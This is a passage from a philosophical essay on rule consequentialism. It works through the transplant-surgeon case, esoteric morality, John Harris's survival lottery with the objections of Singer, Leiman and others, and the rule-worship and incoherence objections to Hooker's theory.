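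Hooker discusses Smart's code with only one rule, "maximise the good", in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. He replies that people who internalised this rule would be disposed to try to comply with it, and would therefore decide by calculation, with the ignorance, bias and mistrust that this involves.

A defender of the two-level view could accept this whole reply and still think that the surgeon acts rightly if she kills. Iain Law (1999) argues that defences of rule consequentialism that appeal to the better results of using it confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. The reply to the collapse objection only has to show that rule consequentialism and act consequentialism give different verdicts, and Law's complaint would be fair only if the reply were also meant to prove rule consequentialism true. The verdicts do differ, because the best code to teach everyone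 forbids an act that act consequentialists would require. Whether a rule consequentialist is entitled to prefer the code's verdict is a separate question, which critics raise when they accuse the theory of rule worship or incoherence.

### Teaching it to one surgeon, or to a few

The reply assumes that everybody learns the same code. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions work by Dale Miller and Leonard Kahn on versions of rule consequentialism that allow different codes for small groups or even individuals. What would be the best code for one surgeon?

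Suppose the surgeon is discreet, unbiased and never wrong about a donor match. If she alone learned the exception that permits the killing, patients wouldn't know about it and so wouldn't fear it. She would not misuse it, and teaching one clause to one person would take little effort. Her ideal code would therefore include the exception, and the same reasoning would justify adding more. Only the limits of her time and memory would keep her code from matching act consequentialism, so the collapse objection succeeds almost completely for this surgeon.

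With a group, the result depends on how well its members keep secrets. Suppose a country has 1,000 surgeons, who all learn the exception at the end of their training, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of never revealing it. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody talks is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. Patients who learned the truth would have reason to be angry about both the killings and their doctors' years of deception. If only ten surgeons knew, the probability that nobody talked would be 99 per cent. The smaller the group, the weaker the rule consequentialist's objection that patients might find out.

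Smart discusses a case that may seem to help, in which the authorities forbid people to water their gardens during a drought. A man secretly waters a secluded bed of flowers and gives the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart thinks an act utilitarian could find reasons for and against this, partly because the man's secret would make it hard for him to urge others to obey. But in a society of act utilitarians, he would clearly be wrong to water the flowers, because what is rational for him is rational for everyone else with the same chance of secrecy.

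Surgeons differ somewhat from the gardeners, who all draw on one supply of water and so do more harm the more of them there are. A secret killing that saves three people does just as much good when other surgeons are secretly doing the same, at least until there are enough deaths for people to notice. So we can't rule out the exception just by asking what would happen if every surgeon killed in secret. We also have to suppose that people know surgeons are allowed to do it.

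People can still have different duties. Surgeons may cut people open with their consent, which the rest of us may not do, and a code that everybody learns, including patients, can easily contain this rule about surgeons.

Hooker thinks that giving everyone the same code, with the same guidelines and goals, fits well with the idea of morality as a shared enterprise. The idea is attractive, but it is a claim about what morality is, and we can't discover it by comparing consequences. If separate codes would do more good, someone who cared only about good outcomes would have no reason to refuse the discreet surgeon her own code. Hooker can refuse because he defends his theory by how well it fits our moral convictions.

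### Morality that only a few people may know

Smart reports that Sidgwick thought it quite probable that utilitarians should not spread their doctrine too widely, since most people are bad at calculating consequences and will often do more good if they don't try. Sidgwick also held that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Philosophers call such a view esoteric morality. Sidgwick published this opinion, though he saw that it would do less harm if few people knew of it. Smart had "no hesitation" in recommending that utilitarians spread their theory as widely as possible, because he thought humanity was in more danger from bad public decisions, especially about the hydrogen bomb, than from private misconduct.

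Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended Sidgwick's position, and Hooker replied to them in *Publicity in Morality* in 2010. On Sidgwick's view, a few reliable surgeons might be right to kill in secret while publicly teaching that no surgeon may ever kill a patient. If the police caught one of them, the others might be right to condemn her. Smart accepts the same consequence in a different case of secret rule-breaking, since he thinks it can be rational to condemn or punish someone for a rational act.

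Hooker and many other rule consequentialists think that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know. Kurt Baier, John Rawls and Bernard Gert also endorsed this publicity requirement. Hooker borrows Rawls's formulation, on which the rules should be such that "general awareness of their universal acceptance would have desirable effects". An exception for secret killings fails this test, because patients would be worse off if they knew that surgeons accepted it.

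A rule consequentialist who assesses codes by the effects of teaching them to everybody does not need a separate publicity requirement. But a follower of Sidgwick would still ask why we should consider only codes taught to everybody, if teaching one code to the public and another to a few surgeons would save more lives.

Harsanyi's belief that anyone could in principle work out the best rules offers a partial answer. Patients could then discover that the best code permitted secret killings, and they would be afraid even if schools never taught it. But this helps only if patients do work out the rules, and most people have no time for moral philosophy. A better answer, for someone who shares Hooker's view that wrongness and blame go together, is that people cannot fairly blame or excuse one another by rules that some of them are not allowed to know. The surgeon could not tell the young man's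 parents why she was entitled to kill him. Even if they learned what she had done, her justification would depend on their never having heard it before. This is a moral reason for making rules public, and a follower of Sidgwick can consistently reject it.

### If complicated codes cost nothing to learn

Hooker's definition excludes people who live after a development that makes complicated or demanding codes much easier to internalise. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes a 2005 version that states this restriction in full. The restriction may be there to protect the theory from the collapse objection, because if learning a code took no effort, it is unclear what would keep the exceptions out.

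If children could learn a moral code of ten thousand clauses in an afternoon, teachers would no longer have a reason to prefer short codes, and the code would include many harmless exceptions. But an exception for secret killings would still frighten patients, because they would all know about it. A better memory also wouldn't make a surgeon less inclined to favour her friends. So the reply to the collapse objection would lose its third part, the difficulty of teaching a long code, but keep the other two.

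The clause matters more if demanding codes also become easy to internalise. Suppose people could learn complete impartiality as easily as children now learn to read, without losing their warmth. Surgeons would not be tempted to favour anyone, and patients would care more about three strangers than about themselves. If people also stopped making mistakes, their ideal code might come very close to act consequentialism. But the surgeon's case would hardly arise, because such a patient, if healthy, would probably agree to give up his organs when the surgeon asked.

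We have good reason to leave such people out when we look for our own code. If we counted them, and they greatly outnumbered us, the best single code might be one that we could never learn, and it would be unreasonable to blame us for breaking it. Hooker can consistently set them aside while insisting on the same code for Michigan and Mississippi, because people in those two states differed in their moral beliefs, not in their ability to learn.

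Still, the boundary is vague. Schools and cheap books have presumably made complicated codes easier to learn, and nobody concludes that people who can read fall outside the theory. The clause also does not settle what would be wrong for the people it excludes. If they have an ideal code of their own, it might permit a surgeon to kill the rare patient who refuses. Hooker could accept that, but he would have to admit that our surgeon's duty to spare the young man depends on facts about how people learn and what they fear. Someone who thinks the surgeon owes it to the young man not to kill him will find this hard to believe.

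### Which difficulties should count?

*Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* (Sauchelli 2025) criticizes Hooker and Mulgan's argument that very demanding moral codes are too burdensome to teach. Both use this argument to try to stop their theories from requiring too much self-sacrifice. The paper does not discuss killing for organs, but some of its objections also apply to that case.

One objection is that people can learn much stranger things than these theories suppose. Buddhist novices learn that there is no enduring self, and whole societies have taught that human sacrifice or witch hunting was right, perhaps just by starting early. Children who can learn such things could surely learn that a surgeon may sometimes kill one patient to save three. A rule consequentialist should therefore not rely on the claim that the exception is hard to teach. She would do better to argue that people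 readily abuse a permission to kill once they have learned it, which the same history also shows.

Sauchelli also doubts that the difficulty of learning a rule can explain why an act is permissible. Suppose I may spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass instead of helping my community. It would be odd if this were permissible because teaching people to give up such pastimes takes too much effort. It would be at least as odd to tell the young man that the surgeon must not kill him because the exception would take too long to teach. Fear and abuse are better explanations because they concern what the permission would do to patients like him. But they are still about patients in general, so they will not satisfy someone who wants the reason to be about him in particular.

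Woollard thinks that people would find it hard to internalise a code on which pain mattered differently on Tuesdays, unless someone could explain what was special about Tuesdays. People learning a code might be equally puzzled to hear that a surgeon may kill to save three people but not two. Woollard is unsure whether a rule consequentialist may count this difficulty against a code, because the ranking of codes must not depend on moral judgments that the best code is supposed to supply.

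Sauchelli's own suggestion is to count difficulties that come from human nature, meaning the traits people typically have because of how the species evolved. Fear of a violent death would presumably qualify. But Sauchelli then asks why the typical traits of a species should determine what a particular person must do, and prefers, within limits, to adjust the rules to each person's capacities, even if this makes the code more complicated. That may be sensible for duties to give to charity, since some people find it much harder than others to make sacrifices. Applied to killing, however, it would reintroduce the case of the discreet and unbiased surgeon, who would now have her own exception. If the adjusted code is public, her patients will know about the exception and look for another surgeon.

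## A public lottery that kills one to save others

A patient can avoid a surgeon who is allowed to kill her, but changing doctors would not protect her from a scheme that put everyone at the same small risk. John Harris imagined such a scheme in *The Survival Lottery* (1975), set in a time when surgeons have perfected transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless Y gets a heart and Z gets lungs. Their doctors say that no organs are available. Y and Z reply that this is not strictly true, because any healthy person has the organs they both need.

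Y and Z accept that doctors cannot simply seize passers-by. They propose that everyone receive a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients, and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, a central computer picks a suitable donor at random and doctors kill him. Harris expects that people would find a euphemism for this, perhaps that citizens "give life" to others. Y and Z would exclude only patients who brought their illness on themselves, such as a heavy smoker with lung cancer, from benefiting. If the scheme threatened to fill the country with old people, who need more transplants, programmers could adjust the draw to keep whatever mix of ages seemed best.

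Rule consequentialists should find the lottery harder to reject than the surgeon's killing. They cannot object to secrecy, because everyone knows about the lottery, or to favouritism, because no doctor chooses the victim. The lottery is also a general rule, which the best code might contain, and Harris thinks utilitarians ought to favour it.

Suppose that 6,000 people in a country of 50 million die each year because they can't get an organ transplant, and that each donor can save three. The lottery would kill 2,000 people a year and save 6,000. Each person's risk of being drawn would be 1 in 25,000 a year. Over a life of eighty years, that risk would be about 1 in 300 and the chance of being saved by the lottery about 1 in 100, so everyone would be more likely to reach old age.

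### Choosing without knowing who is healthy

The case for the lottery is easiest to see with four people. One is healthy, and the other three each need a different one of his organs to survive. None of them knows yet which of the four he is. If they allow the healthy one to be killed for his organs, the other three will live, so each of the four has a 3/4 chance of survival. If they forbid it, only the healthy one will live, so each has a 1/4 chance. Anyone who cares only about surviving will vote to allow the killing, including the person who later turns out to be healthy.

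Harsanyi built a whole theory of morality on choices like this one. He imagined someone who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire. This is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the millionaire must compare the two systems as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in each. If a society has *n* positions, and the people in them have utilities *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on up to *U*ₙ, his expected utility is

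(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

which is simply the average. A rational and impartial chooser therefore prefers the society with the highest average utility. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the average among the four people is 3/4 with the killing and 1/4 without it. The chooser doesn't have to be ignorant of his real position, so long as he tries his best to disregard it.

Harsanyi also gave an argument that doesn't rely on imagined ignorance. He assumed that people's personal and moral preferences are consistent in the way decision theory requires, and that we should morally prefer one option to another whenever somebody personally prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. He proved that our moral preferences must then follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with equal weights if we treat people equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian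 Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a step that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted. If, before the draw, everybody would rather live under the lottery, his assumption about unanimous preferences implies that we should morally prefer it too.

Some evidence suggests that imagining oneself ignorant changes people's judgments. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports experiments with 6,261 participants. Those who first considered a problem without knowing whose position they would occupy later made more utilitarian choices, including in a medical dilemma, and probabilistic reasoning alone did not explain the difference. These results show that the exercise is persuasive, but they leave open whether a healthy person who knows he is healthy has any reason to abide by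 what he would have chosen in ignorance. Harsanyi thought that argument alone could not give him one. We can prove only that he must accept the result *if* he wants to act in a way that an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve.

Impartial people may also disagree about the choice itself. John Rawls put his choosers behind a similar "veil of ignorance" and reached non-utilitarian conclusions. Harsanyi attributed this to Rawls's reliance on the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't settle the choice among the four people, since somebody dies either way. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) mentions critics who ask how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept Harsanyi's principle, or Rawls's.

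One reason for doubt is that people may think it worse to be killed than to die of a disease. Suppose that survival is worth 1, dying of a disease 0, and being killed for one's organs −*k*. The average with the killing is then 3/4 − *k*/4, which is lower than the 1/4 average without it only if *k* is greater than 2. So the added horror of being killed would have to be more than twice as bad as the loss of life. Some people may feel that way, but it is a lot to assume about everybody.

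A better reason to hesitate is that the four people are deciding only what happens to themselves, whereas Harsanyi's impartial chooser is choosing a society to live in. Most people in that society will never need an organ or have to give one, but all of them will live with the lottery. Harsanyi expected rule utilitarians to uphold individual rights except in "very rare and very special cases". A rule consequentialist therefore can't rely on the odds of 3/4 and 1/4 alone, and has to consider the lottery's other effects.

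### Cake, dread and dishonest programmers

Peter Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, agrees with Harris that we are responsible for deaths we deliberately allow, and has no objection in principle to killing one person to save four. But he thinks the lottery would make people less healthy by weakening their reason to look after themselves, a problem familiar to insurers. Someone who loves rich food now has a reason to restrain himself, because the food will damage his heart. Under the lottery, he could eat what he likes and get a new heart from a healthier person. Restraint might even raise his chance of being killed, since the computer would pass over people whose organs were already in poor condition.

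Harris's exception for self-inflicted illness is meant to deal with such people, but Singer doubts that anyone could apply it. Nearly everyone eats sugar, which some nutritionists blame for diseases of the heart, stomach, liver and kidneys. Officials would also have to consider eggs, meat, alcohol, careless driving, dangerous sports and stressful jobs. Singer thinks that either the imprudent would benefit at the expense of the prudent, and the community's health would decline until more people died than would have without the scheme, or the state would regulate almost everything people do, and organized crime would profit from selling banned foods such as cake.

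It is less clear than Singer suggests that the lottery would increase deaths. In the invented country, 6,000 people die each year without the lottery. With it, one person dies for every three who need organs, so deaths would exceed 6,000 only if more than 18,000 people a year needed them. People's habits would have to become much worse for organ failure to triple, and heart failure is unpleasant even for someone who is sure of a new heart. Bad habits also cause strokes and other conditions that no transplant can cure, so the true threshold is lower, but Singer would need to show that it is low enough to be reached. Officials might also choose a policy between his two extremes, such as giving heavy smokers a lower place in the queue. This would be only roughly fair, but it would keep some of the incentive to stay healthy.

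Green (1979), in *Harris's Modest Proposal*, adds that the lottery reverses natural selection and so "guarantees progressive genetic decline". Much ordinary medicine also helps people with inherited weaknesses survive, and many people who need organs have already had their children. Any decline would be slow, and later generations might find other remedies.

Dread would come much sooner. Harris imagines people who hear boots on the stairs at night and fear that their number has come up. He replies that the risk might be smaller than that of dying on the roads, which few people lose sleep over. People could not avoid the draw by staying away from hospital, so this fear would not lead to deaths as a fear of surgeons might. It could outweigh the lottery's benefits only by making people miserable. Suppose that the 4,000 people saved on balance each year would each live another forty years. Dread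 would cancel that gain if a year of it were as bad for the average inhabitant as losing about 28 hours of life.

People might fear the lottery more than they fear road accidents, because drivers can slow down or tell themselves that accidents happen to other people, but nobody can lower their risk in a random draw by being careful. On the other hand, patients with failing organs and their families already live in dread, often for much longer than a donor would. Harris argues that the lottery would reduce the number of people who go through this. He also suggests that it might take a long period of "education or propaganda" to overcome our abhorrence of the scheme. Hooker would ask only how hard it would be to bring up children to accept it.

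Teaching children to accept the lottery would probably be very hard, since they would have to become adults who accept death without resisting if chosen. Harris says that saintliness would be "mandatory" in such a society. Carolyn Morillo, one of his early critics, wondered whether we already require it of people who are eligible for a military draft. Green finds the comparison misleading, because a draft is better understood as a risk that people run to avoid a greater harm. But the lottery also fits that description before the draw. The two differ after people are chosen, because most conscripts can hope to return, while the lottery's donors are certain to die.

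Many donors would therefore run, and others would have to catch them. Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, defines the correct moral rule as the one with the best expected results if all morally motivated people followed it. The rule therefore has to work even though other people will act as they would have anyway. If a tenth of the population never accepted the lottery, about 200 of the 2,000 people drawn each year would see nothing wrong with escaping, and many of the rest would presumably panic. Police would have to search houses, and relatives would lie to them. People could also escape in advance by ruining their own organs, which would make Singer's problem worse.

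The people who ran the lottery might abuse it. Harris admits that it would be "a powerful weapon" for anyone willing and able to misuse it, and asks whether we could ever trust the programmers. Officials could hold the random draw in public so that people could check it was honest. But the computer has to find a *suitable* donor, so someone must decide who is suitable, as well as which patients are to blame for their illness and what mix of ages the country should have. Harris added the rules about blame and age to make the scheme fairer and more attractive, but they bring back much of the discretion that the lottery was supposed to remove.

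Finally, there may be other ways to get the organs. The lottery already gives priority to organs from people who have died naturally, and Y and Z would gladly accept artificial ones. Collecting more organs from the dead would reduce the number of draws without frightening anybody.

A less comfortable alternative is to hold the draw only among the patients. Suppose three patients need a heart, lungs and a liver respectively. If the draw picks the one with the bad heart, doctors could kill him and give his lungs and liver to the other two. One person dies and three live, counting a healthy person who was left out of the draw. The general lottery produces the same numbers when it picks the healthy person. Each patient would gladly enter the draw, since it raises his chance of survival from zero to 2/3. Healthy people would have nothing to fear from it and would keep their reasons to stay healthy.

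Harris rejects a lottery held only among the dying patients, on behalf of Y and Z. They say it would treat the unfortunate as a class whose lives are worth less. They also reject the reply that they are going to die anyway, because under the general lottery they are not. Their complaint about equality is reasonable, but it gives a rule consequentialist a reason to prefer the general lottery only if the inequality itself makes things worse. She can point out that the patients' lottery saves as many lives with less fear and less need for force. It would not always work, because illness in one organ often damages others and because two patients who each need a kidney cannot help each other. Where it did work, Harris's general lottery would not belong in the best code.

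### The complaint of the person drawn

Other critics object on behalf of the person the lottery selects. Leiman (1983), in *Therapeutic Homicide*, says that the lottery puts the healthy person, whom Harris calls A, in "double jeopardy". Chance has already made Y and Z ill and left A healthy, so A has won one lottery, and Y and Z now demand another. If they may do that, then A should be allowed to demand a third once he has lost the second.

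Richard Trammell and Thomas Wren had already accused Harris of starting an endless series of lotteries. Green replies that they were thinking of a lottery that moved organs around without saving more lives. Y and Z want a draw because it will save two people by killing one, while another draw after A has lost would only put someone else in his place. This answers the charge of an endless series, but A can still ask why he had to enter. Harris thinks that A has done no more to deserve his healthy heart than Y has done to deserve a diseased one, and that a rule protecting A favors the lives of the fortunate. Singer likewise thinks that dying because of a draw is no more arbitrary than dying because of a kidney disease. They may be right about luck, but even if A has been lucky, it doesn't follow that other people may take his heart.

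Harris mainly replies that forbidding the lottery also kills innocent people. If doctors refuse to treat a patient and he dies, Y and Z say, the doctors have killed him "as sure as shooting", and refusing to find organs is no different. Leiman answers with a case in which two men in a desert have one flask of water, enough for only one to reach safety. The flask's owner may drink it and let his companion die, but he may not stab his companion. So there is sometimes a moral difference between killing and letting die, and Harris cannot assume there is none between killing A and failing to save Y and Z.

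J. G. Hanink argued that killing A differs from letting Y and Z die in what people intend. Harris (1978) quotes him in *Hanink on the Survival Lottery* as saying that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save them without seeking theirs. Harris had anticipated something like this in the original article, where Y and Z say that they don't want A dead, only his organs, and that it is just too bad if he cannot live without them. Leiman compares them to a gunman who says he was merely practising his aim on the sheriff's heart. Leiman seems right, because hardly anything would count as intentional killing if taking someone's heart for a transplant did not.

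Harris thought the right of self-defence was the most promising ground for objecting to the lottery. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, someone else may kill me to save P and Q, and many people are unwilling to accept that. He found the objection paradoxical, because the lottery would make all of us more likely to reach old age. Y and Z also claim the same right for themselves, since anyone who lives on after they die does so "over their dead bodies". But Leiman points out that A is not attacking them. A has done no more to endanger them than any other healthy person has, and being drawn in the lottery does not make him an aggressor.

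Singer answered the charge that the lottery violates people's rights differently, by proposing to make it voluntary. People could join a mutual benefit society, and only its members would run the risks and receive the organs. If they knew what they were agreeing to, Singer thinks it would be hard to call their selection unfair. Such a society would attract people who expected to fall ill, and would soon be short of healthy donors unless it enrolled people young. A member might also change his mind when he is selected. We do not usually hold people to promises to let others kill them, and if the society must let him leave, nearly everyone selected will do the same.

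Harris's own lottery is compulsory. A would have had better prospects under it, but that doesn't mean he agreed to it. Harsanyi's chooser is imaginary, so A, who may have opposed the lottery all his life, can deny that anyone chose on his behalf.

### A society that is used to the lottery

Harris imagined travellers who find a society of people like ourselves on another planet, where everyone accepts the lottery and it plainly saves many lives. He wondered whether we would still be confident that the lottery is wrong if we came across such a society. If its inhabitants grew up with the lottery and fear it no more than we fear traffic, dread is no longer an objection. If donors go when they are called, there is little evasion, and if the programmers are honest, there is no abuse.

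Singer's objection would survive better, because people who trust the lottery completely might be even more careless about their health. But if the lottery still saves many lives, their carelessness has only reduced its benefits. There would still be good reason to give up the lottery wherever artificial organs, or organs from the dead, would work as well, because the availability of these alternatives does not depend on how people feel about the lottery. Where no alternative would work, a rule consequentialist has no objections left.

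She could not say that the lottery is right for them and wrong for us, at least if she follows Hooker, who wants one code for every society. If children very like ours can grow up content with the lottery, that is strong evidence that ours could too. Hooker uses his preference for conventional morality only to break ties between codes, and here one code saves thousands of lives. Giving priority to the worst off would not count against the lottery either, since people with failing hearts are among the worst off.

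She may well doubt that such a society could exist, since it is hard to believe that people who love their lives, and their children's lives, would give them up without a struggle. As long as she has good evidence that they would resist, she has good reason to condemn the lottery. But her theory forbids it only if facts of this kind hold, and on Harris's planet they do not. If the man whose number has just come up there asked her whether the doctors may kill him, she would have to say yes, whereas Leiman would say no whether or not earlier donors had resisted.

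## A promise to a dying man that would be better broken

A man dying on a desert island asks his friend to give his fortune to a jockey club. The friend, who controls the money, promises to do so. After he is rescued, the friend realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Should he keep it?

Smart told this story in 1956 to show where act and rule utilitarians disagree. Breaking a promise usually weakens people's faith in promising, but not if nobody hears about it. Smart could find only small harms in breaking this one. The friend would become slightly less reliable about keeping promises, and he would feel uneasy about having to lie whenever someone asked what the dead man had wanted. Smart was fairly sure that he would keep the promise himself, but he took this as a fact about his habits, not about what he ought to do. He added that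 if a note in a bottle washed ashore and exposed the friend, it would be rational for the rest of us to condemn him, even though he had done the most rational thing.

A rule consequentialist asks which rule about such promises would be best for people to accept. It is hard for anyone to check whether a promise to a dying person has been kept, and the person who cares most about it never finds out. If people felt free to break such promises whenever they could do so secretly and to good effect, the promises would give a dying person little comfort, unless he happened to want what his friend would have done anyway. The best code therefore probably requires the friend to give the money to the jockey club.

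To bring the case closer to the surgeon's, suppose the hospital would use the money to save three patients who will otherwise certainly die. Many people would want the friend to break his promise, and a rule consequentialist could agree if the best rule about promises allows exceptions when lives are at stake. The surgeon also has a good rule and a case in which breaking it would do more good, since she knows that nobody would ever discover the killing and that three people will certainly die if she refuses. But most people are far less willing to let her break her rule.

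Smart would not have given that unwillingness much weight. He refused to settle the matter by consulting common moral opinion, which he thought contained much superstition and confusion. He asked what reason anyone could have for keeping any rule once she was certain that breaking it would do more good.

### The navigator and the almanac

Smart granted that if a rule gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases, following it is sensible for anyone who has no time to calculate or cannot trust himself to be impartial. But suppose someone has worked out the consequences, has every reason to trust his calculation, and finds that breaking the rule would give better results in this case. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey the rule anyway and let avoidable misery happen.

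Mill compared moral rules to the tables in the Nautical Almanac, which sailors use because they cannot stop to do the astronomy at sea. Smart pointed out that those tables always agree with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. He therefore imagined a sun, moon and planets that occasionally behaved irregularly, so that the tables gave a ship's true position only 99 per cent of the time, while a long calculation always gave it. A navigator in a hurry would still use the tables. But if he had done the calculation, was sure of it and found that it disagreed with the tables, he would be foolish to trust them.

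Smart argued that British drivers have a reason to keep to the left only because the rule helps them predict what other drivers will do, even though the rule seems to provide a reason by itself. In a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what the law required, a driver who knew that the law required driving on the left should drive on the right. The surgeon has no use for such a prediction, because her operation will save three people whatever other surgeons do.

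A navigator can check a printed table against the ship's true position, which doesn't depend on the table. Smart assumes that we can likewise check a rule against the right act, namely the one with the best consequences. Rule consequentialists deny this, because they hold that the best code is what *makes* acts right or wrong, so the surgeon has no independent answer to check it against. Smart therefore has not caught them in a simple mistake, but they still have to explain why the surgeon should care about the code when she can see that two more people will die if she follows it than if she breaks it.

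### A dilemma about reasons

Suikkanen separates two objections that critics often treat as one. Both concern cases in which the best code requires one act but another act would have better consequences. Both also rely on Parfit's idea that an act can be right only if we have good enough reasons to do it. If the surgeon is right to refuse, the reasons for refusing must be strong enough to justify letting three people die.

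The rule-worship objection is that a rule consequentialist can tell her to refuse to kill one person to save three, but cannot explain why she should. If he says only that the best code forbids the killing, he is asking her to follow rules for their own sake.

The incoherence objection arises when the rule consequentialist explains why he favours this code. He says that its general acceptance would have the best consequences, so he seems to believe that our reasons come from how good the consequences are. But this belief supports the killing, because it is better for three people to live than for one. To defend the refusal he needs another kind of reason, and then he appears to hold both that only good consequences give us reasons and that something else does too.

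He is therefore in trouble whether he offers no reason for the refusal or the only reason he seems to have. He could avoid this by adding exceptions to the code until it never forbade the best act, but his theory would then collapse into act consequentialism.

Critics who call this incoherent do not always mean that it is a flat contradiction, as Rajczi observes in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*. Eric Wiland, whose statement of the objection Rajczi borrows, says it looks "rather arbitrary" to judge rules by the good they do and then refuse to judge acts in the same way. Bernard Williams thought it irrational to keep a rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good. These complaints differ in strength, and a reply that removes the contradiction may still leave the arbitrariness.

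### Sue, who does not aim at the best outcome

Hooker replies that the incoherence objection relies on an aim of maximising the good, which neither his theory nor anyone who accepts it needs to have. The theory selects rules by the expected value of their internalisation and judges acts by those rules. On Hooker's view, it has no further principle requiring everybody to bring about as much good as possible, so the refusal does not contradict the theory.

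*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes a rule consequentialist called Sue, whose deepest moral aim is to act in ways she could defend from an impartial standpoint. She thinks she can do this by following rules that have an impartial justification, and that rule consequentialism best identifies those rules. If Sue were the surgeon, she could refuse to kill without frustrating any of her moral aims, because minimizing deaths was never her ultimate goal. She would still be sorry that three people had died.

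Whether Sue can say this depends on how she became a rule consequentialist. Hooker distinguishes two routes. One starts from the idea that the goal of morality is to produce good consequences. It supposedly follows that the best moral theory is the one whose acceptance would have the best consequences, and defenders of this argument claim that this theory is rule consequentialism. A surgeon who took this route is in difficulty, because she adopted the rules to serve a goal and can now see that following them will set it back.

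She could answer, as many rule consequentialists have, that people do more good if they are rule consequentialists, because they can then rely on one another. But this shows at most that it is good for her to be the sort of surgeon who refuses. As Chappell argues in *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022), even if people do better when rules guide them, that is no reason to make rules the criterion of right.

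Hooker himself thinks the argument from the goal of morality is weak. Many people reject its starting point, which it does nothing to support. It also treats the theory that would be most useful to believe as the correct one, though the two could be different. He is more sympathetic to the claim that rule consequentialism would have the best effects if people accepted it, but he admits that this is far from settled.

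Hooker instead argues from how well the theory fits our firmest moral convictions. He seeks what Rawls called reflective equilibrium between convictions and principle. Hooker's example of a firm conviction is that torturing people for fun is wrong. No theory that denied this could be more credible than the conviction itself. If Sue became a rule consequentialist for this reason, her refusal doesn't defeat any goal of hers. Her conviction that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save three was part of her evidence for the theory.

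Smart refused to consider this kind of evidence, so Sue's answer would not have persuaded him. But he too started from convictions he could not prove. He addressed "good hearted and benevolent people" and asked them to rely on their benevolence, and someone who lacked it would have no more reason to accept his starting point than he had to accept Hooker's. Hooker starts from a larger set of convictions, including some that conflict with unrestricted benevolence.

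Sue's conviction supports the theory, and the theory is then meant to explain the conviction. This isn't viciously circular, since scientists also test theories against observations that the theories go on to explain. But the explanation has to be a good one, and the more recent critics think Hooker's is not.

### What the critics still want explained

Arneson (2005) says Hooker's "brilliant work" has unsettled a complacent consensus against rule consequentialism. Hooker nevertheless lists him among the philosophers who find the theory's account of ultimate moral reasons implausible, even if its verdicts are acceptable. On this complaint, the theory must both match our convictions about the surgeon and give the correct reason why she is right to refuse.

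Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, replaces the old dilemma with a new one. Either the theory is inconsistent or it is "desperately unmotivated" as a form of consequentialism, because it depends on some ultimate value that is not consequentialist. Card mainly argues that even if the surgeon's refusal fits our convictions perfectly, this fit adds no consequentialist value to what she does. One could object that he has mistaken a method of testing theories for a theory of value. He answers that the method then cannot defend the theory at all, since it supplies nothing of value to weigh against the lives lost.

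Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, responded to these arguments a few months later. Someone with his view can grant that the refusal has no special value. He uses value to rank codes, and an act can be right because the best code requires it, even if it isn't the most valuable act available. But then it is fair to ask why a person who is not trying to do as much good as possible should care so much about how much good a *code* would do. Law found the same gap in 1999. Giving up the overarching concern to maximise the good gets rule consequentialists out of the original dilemma but leaves them with the problem of motivating and justifying their theory.

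Rajczi thinks Hooker has defeated the usual incoherence objection and constructs a version that does not mention anybody's aims. Rule consequentialists select the rules whose acceptance would produce the most of some good, such as well-being. This suggests that well-being matters fundamentally and that more of it is better. It is also natural to think that we have reason to bring about what is good, and more reason to bring about more of it. If so, the surgeon has more moral reason to kill than to refuse, whatever her motives are and however she came to accept the theory. Rajczi grants that none of these steps is logically required. But anyone who rejects one needs another account of the surgeon's reasons, and he considers several.

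Adding a further good, such as a fairer distribution of well-being, does not help. We would then have more reason to do what produces more fairness, and sometimes that would also mean breaking the rules. A rule consequentialist might say instead that persons are valuable, and that this gives the surgeon a reason not to kill the young man. That is plausible, but the reason is only accidentally connected with the code, because she would have it whether or not general acceptance of a rule against killing did the most good.

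Parfit offered another foundation. He argued that the principles that would make things go best are also the only ones everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and that we ought to follow them for *that* reason. The surgeon would then have a coherent reason to refuse. Rajczi objects that this reason would ultimately come from a Kantian idea about what people can will, so the theory would be consequentialist in its rules but not in its foundations. A reader who doesn't mind what we call the theory may think this a minor drawback.

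Sue's desire to do what is impartially defensible does not help her much. Rawls's principles of justice and T. M. Scanlon's principles that nobody could reasonably reject are impartially defensible too, and Sue cannot be bound to follow every impartially defensible set of principles. She has to say that she has decisive reason to follow the correct impartial rules, which she takes to be the rule consequentialist ones, but that is the claim we wanted her to explain.

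Sue could treat it as a basic fact that we have decisive moral reason to follow the best code. This is consistent, and Rajczi thinks it may be the best answer available. However, it does little to help someone who is puzzled by a moral requirement. If I ask why I should not take your things, you can reply that you matter as much as I do, and that the theft would set you back as much as it helped me. A determined sceptic would not be satisfied, but most people would be less puzzled. But if the surgeon asks why she must let three people die, Sue can tell her only that the best code requires it and that we have reason to follow the best code. Rajczi counts this as a drawback to be weighed against the theory's merits and its rivals' drawbacks, not as a refutation.

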